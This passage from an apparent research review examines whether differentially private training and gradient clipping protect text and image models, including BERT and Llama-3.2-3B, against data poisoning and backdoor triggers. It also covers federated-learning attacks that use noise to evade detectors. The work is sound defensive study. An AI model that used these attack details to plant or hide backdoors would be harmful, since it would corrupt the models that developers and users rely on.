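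A standard backdoor, a white square in the corner of pictures of clothes, performed badly. It gave a lower limit on ε of at most 0.11, even when the researchers clipped gradients but added no noise, which makes the guaranteed ε infinite. Such attacks rely on poisoned examples with very large gradients, and clipping shrinks them. The researchers therefore designed poison that pushes the model in a direction in which clean examples vary little, so that even a small push is easy to detect.

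The table shows the best results for a small neural network that sorts two kinds of clothing and starts from the same parameters in every run.

| Guaranteed ε | Highest measured lower limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 6.6 |

In the paper's main comparison, most of the gaps across three datasets were below a factor of about 12, so better analysis can't shrink ε indefinitely. For the network in the third row, no valid proof of pure differential privacy could give an ε below 0.89.

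A 4.5-fold gap in ε makes a large difference for poisoning. With five poisoned examples, ε = 4 allows a factor of about 485 million, while ε = 0.89 would allow a factor of about 86. It is unclear from the measurement which is closer to the truth. The audit also lets the attacker choose the strange input that best reveals the poison. An attacker who wants a particular harmful behaviour has less freedom and may achieve less.

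The clipping limit C and the randomness of the starting parameters both had a large effect on the measured limit, though the usual calculation of ε leaves them out. The noise grows in proportion to C, so the guaranteed ε is the same for any C. But with a guaranteed ε of 4 and ordinary random starting parameters, raising C from 0.5 to 2 raised the measured limit from 0.08 to 0.54. At the same ε and C = 1, the measured limit was 0.75 with fixed starting parameters and 0.20 with ordinary random ones. All these networks had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so models with the same ε and similar accuracy can differ greatly in how strongly this attack affects them. Both effects were weaker on a dataset of shopping records.

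### Private training against poisoned text

The practical case for DP-SGD as a defence began with Hong and colleagues (2020), who found, according to Goldblum and colleagues, that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. DP-SGD clips gradients to limit their length and adds noise that blurs their direction. Hong and colleagues reported that it protected against some poisoning attacks, but *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* describes their results on backdoors as not promising.

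Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had more success with text in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*. They poisoned three datasets: film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and short factual questions (TREC). The trigger was the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a text, and the poison made up less than 0.5% of each dataset. The table gives results for BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, trained as a classifier. Each cell shows accuracy on clean texts, then how many percentage points the trigger added to the rate of the attacker's chosen mistake.

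| Dataset (poisoned examples) | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (100) | 88.2 / 90.7 | 84.8 / −0.9 | 86.4 / 4.3 |
| DBPedia (500) | 95.6 / 75.1 | 99.2 / −0.2 | 99.1 / 0.0 |
| TREC (25) | 95.8 / 100 | 92.8 / 95.0 | 87.2 / 80.2 |

On the two datasets with longer texts, either measure alone almost eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. (The ordinary DBPedia model looks like an unlucky run, since very loose clipping gave an accuracy of 99% or more.) On TREC, neither worked well alone, but using both at the same settings reduced the trigger's effect to 30.8 points, with an accuracy of 87.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is harder to suppress on TREC because the questions are short, so the trigger makes up more of each one.

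Xu and colleagues report their clipping limits and noise levels but no ε. When they combined clipping with noise, the noise level σ was between 0.005 and 0.1. At σ = 0.005, a gradient at the clipping limit shifts the batch's gradient sum by 200 standard deviations of the noise, so anyone who saw the sum could tell whether that example was in the batch. Noise levels in this range are far too low for a useful guarantee, so the k-document bound cannot explain why these attacks failed.

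Some of the protection also depended on the attacker not adapting. For a small convolutional network on DBPedia, one clipping limit reduced the trigger's effect to 0.2 points. When the attacker used a trained model to search for effective trigger words, the same limit left an effect of 98.6 points. A limit a hundred times tighter stopped that attack too, and accuracy fell by about two points.

### A larger model with a stated ε

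In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a much larger model, the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B, and reported ε. They fine-tuned it to label 67,349 film-review snippets as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a trigger, the letters "cf", at a random place in some snippets and gave them the target label. The table shows how often the trigger produced that label, averaged over five runs.

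| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

An attack with 67 poisoned records almost always succeeded without private training and rarely succeeded with it. Private training made almost no difference when 3,367 records, or 5% of the data, were poisoned. The model trained without poison or privacy was right on about 96% of clean snippets, compared with about 94% for the private models at ε = 8 and 88% to 90% at ε = 1.

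Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound. Protection does weaken as k grows, but the attack succeeded far less often than the bound allows. If the clean rate is about 1%, the bound at ε = 1 no longer limits the success rate once there are five records. With a δ of around 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian formula would allow a 50% success rate with about nine records. The attack used 67 records and succeeded 2% of the time.

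The guarantee also does not easily explain the small difference between the two private columns. At ε = 8, a single poisoned record makes the bound vacuous, yet the model resisted 67 records almost as well as it did at ε = 1. This suggests that clipping, which applies at both levels, provides much of the protection, although the experiment did not test clipping alone. The attack may also have been weak, since the attacker did not try to adapt it to private training.

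*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* finds similar resistance in image classifiers. The attacker put a small patch on some images of one class and relabelled them as another. When the attacker poisoned 10% of that class in CIFAR-10, about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate to 1% or less. Accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary model. DP-SGD's results depended on the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping limit. With a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping, the backdoor could survive even though accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that such a model barely learns what normal images look like but still picks up the repetitive patch.

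Other defences sometimes did better in the same experiments. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in their context. It kept the attack's success rate at about 8% at every level of poisoning, including 3,367 records, with an accuracy of 93% to 94%. But ONION works only if the trigger is out of place, and an attacker could choose an ordinary phrase. In the image experiments, a private method called PATE gave the best trade-off between accuracy and attack success when its noise was switched off. PATE trains separate "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then uses their votes to label examples for a "student" model. Discarding examples on which too few teachers agreed removed most of the poison, but without noise PATE does not guarantee differential privacy.

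*DP-InstaHide* (2021) is also motivated by the sharp loss of performance that private training causes. Its method blends training images and adds noise to them, and the paper reports that such changes nullify poisoning attacks while reducing accuracy only slightly. Mixing k images at a time makes the privacy guarantee at least k times stronger than adding noise alone.

### When private training did worse

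Oprea and Jagielski reached the opposite conclusion, that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they poisoned the training data by replacing five examples with copies of that image under the wrong label, and then measured the model's loss on the image, which is higher when the model gives the correct label a lower probability.

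They score a defence by comparing three models:

vulnerability = (L_private, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean) / (L_ordinary, poisoned − L_ordinary, clean).

A score of 0 means the defended model does as well under attack as an ordinary model that was not attacked, and a score of 1 means it does no better than an ordinary poisoned model. The private models used objective perturbation.

| ε | Accuracy on MNIST | Median vulnerability, MNIST | Median vulnerability, synthetic data |
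|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

Scores got worse as privacy got stronger. Oprea and Jagielski also measured "friendly fire", the harm a defence does to examples that nobody attacked. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, private training noticeably raised the loss about 37% of the time for the median example.

A score of 27 can overstate the poison's effect on a private model, because the score also includes the loss added by the privacy noise. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on an image is 0.02 before the attack and 0.03 after it, while a private model's loss is 0.285 before and 0.29 after. The private model's score is (0.29 − 0.02)/(0.03 − 0.02) = 27, although the poison raised its loss by only half as much as the ordinary model's. The score can also become very large when the attack barely affects the ordinary model, because the denominator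 is then close to zero.

The results are therefore compatible with the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which limits how much poisoned data can change a private model but not how much worse a private model performs than an ordinary one. But a wrong answer affects the user in the same way whether it was caused by poison or by the noise added during private training.

Oprea and Jagielski found that poisoning and the noise added by private training tend to do damage on the same examples. The correlation between the damage from one poisoned point and the accuracy of private models on the same example was −0.83 on MNIST and −0.96 on synthetic data. Random noise switched the classification between "3" and "5" for the same images that an attacker could easily switch.

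Waheed and colleagues may have found such a large benefit because their backdoors used unusual triggers. Random noise is unlikely to make a classifier respond to "cf", so the private model starts with a low rate of the planted behaviour. Noise is similarly unlikely to make a language model produce an attacker's exact command, but it could more easily weaken a refusal that the model has only just learned.

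### Clipping without noise

To find out why DP-SGD had worked for others, Oprea and Jagielski tested clipping without noise on the same MNIST task. Clipping scored below 1, meaning it did better than ordinary training, for 45% of the images at a clipping limit of 0.1, 60% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.4. At the best limit, 0.2, the median score was 0.24, and accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.7% without clipping. Private training with objective perturbation, which does not clip, did worse than ordinary training at every ε and every percentile they reported.

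Tighter clipping was not always better. At a limit of 0.05, accuracy fell to 88% and the median score rose to 5.7. Even at 0.2, a quarter of the images had a score above 2, so clipping left some of them more exposed than ordinary training did.

Oprea and Jagielski conclude that the earlier successes of DP-SGD probably came from clipping. The audit results are consistent with this, since the measured ε was more sensitive to the clipping limit than to the noise. But the text experiments show that noise can help too. For BERT on film reviews, noise alone cut the trigger's effect from 90.7 to 4.3 points, and on TREC, clipping and noise together worked much better than clipping alone. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* finds that more noise generally lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy.

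Clipping without noise therefore looks like an easy partial defence, but it does not guarantee any limit on what an attacker can achieve. In the audit, when the researchers clipped gradients, fixed the starting parameters and added no noise, they could tell clean and poisoned models apart every time.

### Federated learning

Xie and colleagues compared their guarantees with actual attacks by malicious users in federated learning. They certified a lower bound on the attacker's expected loss and identified predictions that k malicious users could not change.

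Stronger privacy always raised the certified cost of an attack, but not always the number of certified predictions, because the extra noise also narrowed the gap between the top two labels. With 200 users and an MNIST task of telling 0s from 1s, the certificates covered the largest number of malicious users, about four, at an ε of about 0.63, where clean accuracy was 97%. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and about 0.22 for judging the mood of tweets.

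At the same ε, clipping the whole update and clipping each layer of the network separately produced different numbers of certified predictions, and neither method was best on every dataset. When data differed more between users, the shared model was less accurate, so the certificates covered fewer attackers.

Xie and colleagues report that their limit on attack cost was generally tight when there were few malicious users or the attack was strong. The result for few malicious users is partly automatic. With one malicious user and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to fall by only about 10%, so even an attack that has no effect comes within about 10% of the bound. The result for strong attacks is more informative, because it suggests that the gap Ma and colleagues found was partly due to weak attacks.

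These guarantees rely on a trusted server that clips each user's update and adds the noise. In another common design, users' devices add the noise themselves, and an attacker who controls a device can ignore the procedure. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in such systems. The researchers found that malicious participants who followed the private procedure had much less success, but that the noise hid their updates from existing detection methods. Participants who skipped the noise were more effective but easier to detect.

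Li and colleagues then developed an attack that avoided this trade-off. At a moderate privacy level, it had an average success rate of 90.3% against six leading defences on three image datasets and one text dataset. Every countermeasure they tried made the model less useful or less private. This result is consistent with the k-document bound, which assumes that attackers cannot interfere with the private training itself.

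### The missing test on generated text

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a text-generating model with DP-SGD on poisoned text and measures how often the model then writes the planted output. The Llama experiment comes closest, but the researchers gave the model a classification layer, so it chose between two labels instead of generating text.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tests private fine-tuning of language models under attack. At ε = 4, DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate to 0%, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks that required the model to learn a new ability. However, the attack is hidden in the software that comes with the model and is designed to steal secrets from the fine-tuning data. Such malicious code can also detect DP-SGD and switch it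 off, which poisoned text cannot do.

Results for classifiers may not carry over to generated text. A backdoor in a classifier needs to change only one choice, whereas one in a language model may need to produce dozens of correct tokens in a row, so noise could disrupt it more easily. But every token of a poisoned document contributes to its gradient, and a document can repeat the trigger and the planted text many times. Clipping limits the combined effect of repetition within one example, but not across many examples.

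A test would also have to distinguish resistance to poison from general damage to the model's writing. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models wrote texts that were at least 77% shorter, at least 9% less grammatical and at least 10% less varied in their word pairs. A model that stops after a sentence may never reach the planted command, so a low attack rate would be weak evidence that the defence works. If the planted behaviour is gibberish, as in several of the pretraining attacks, noise from private training might by itself produce text that looks like a successful attack. To rule out these errors, researchers would need to train private and ordinary models on both clean and poisoned data, and check how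 well each model writes when the trigger is absent.
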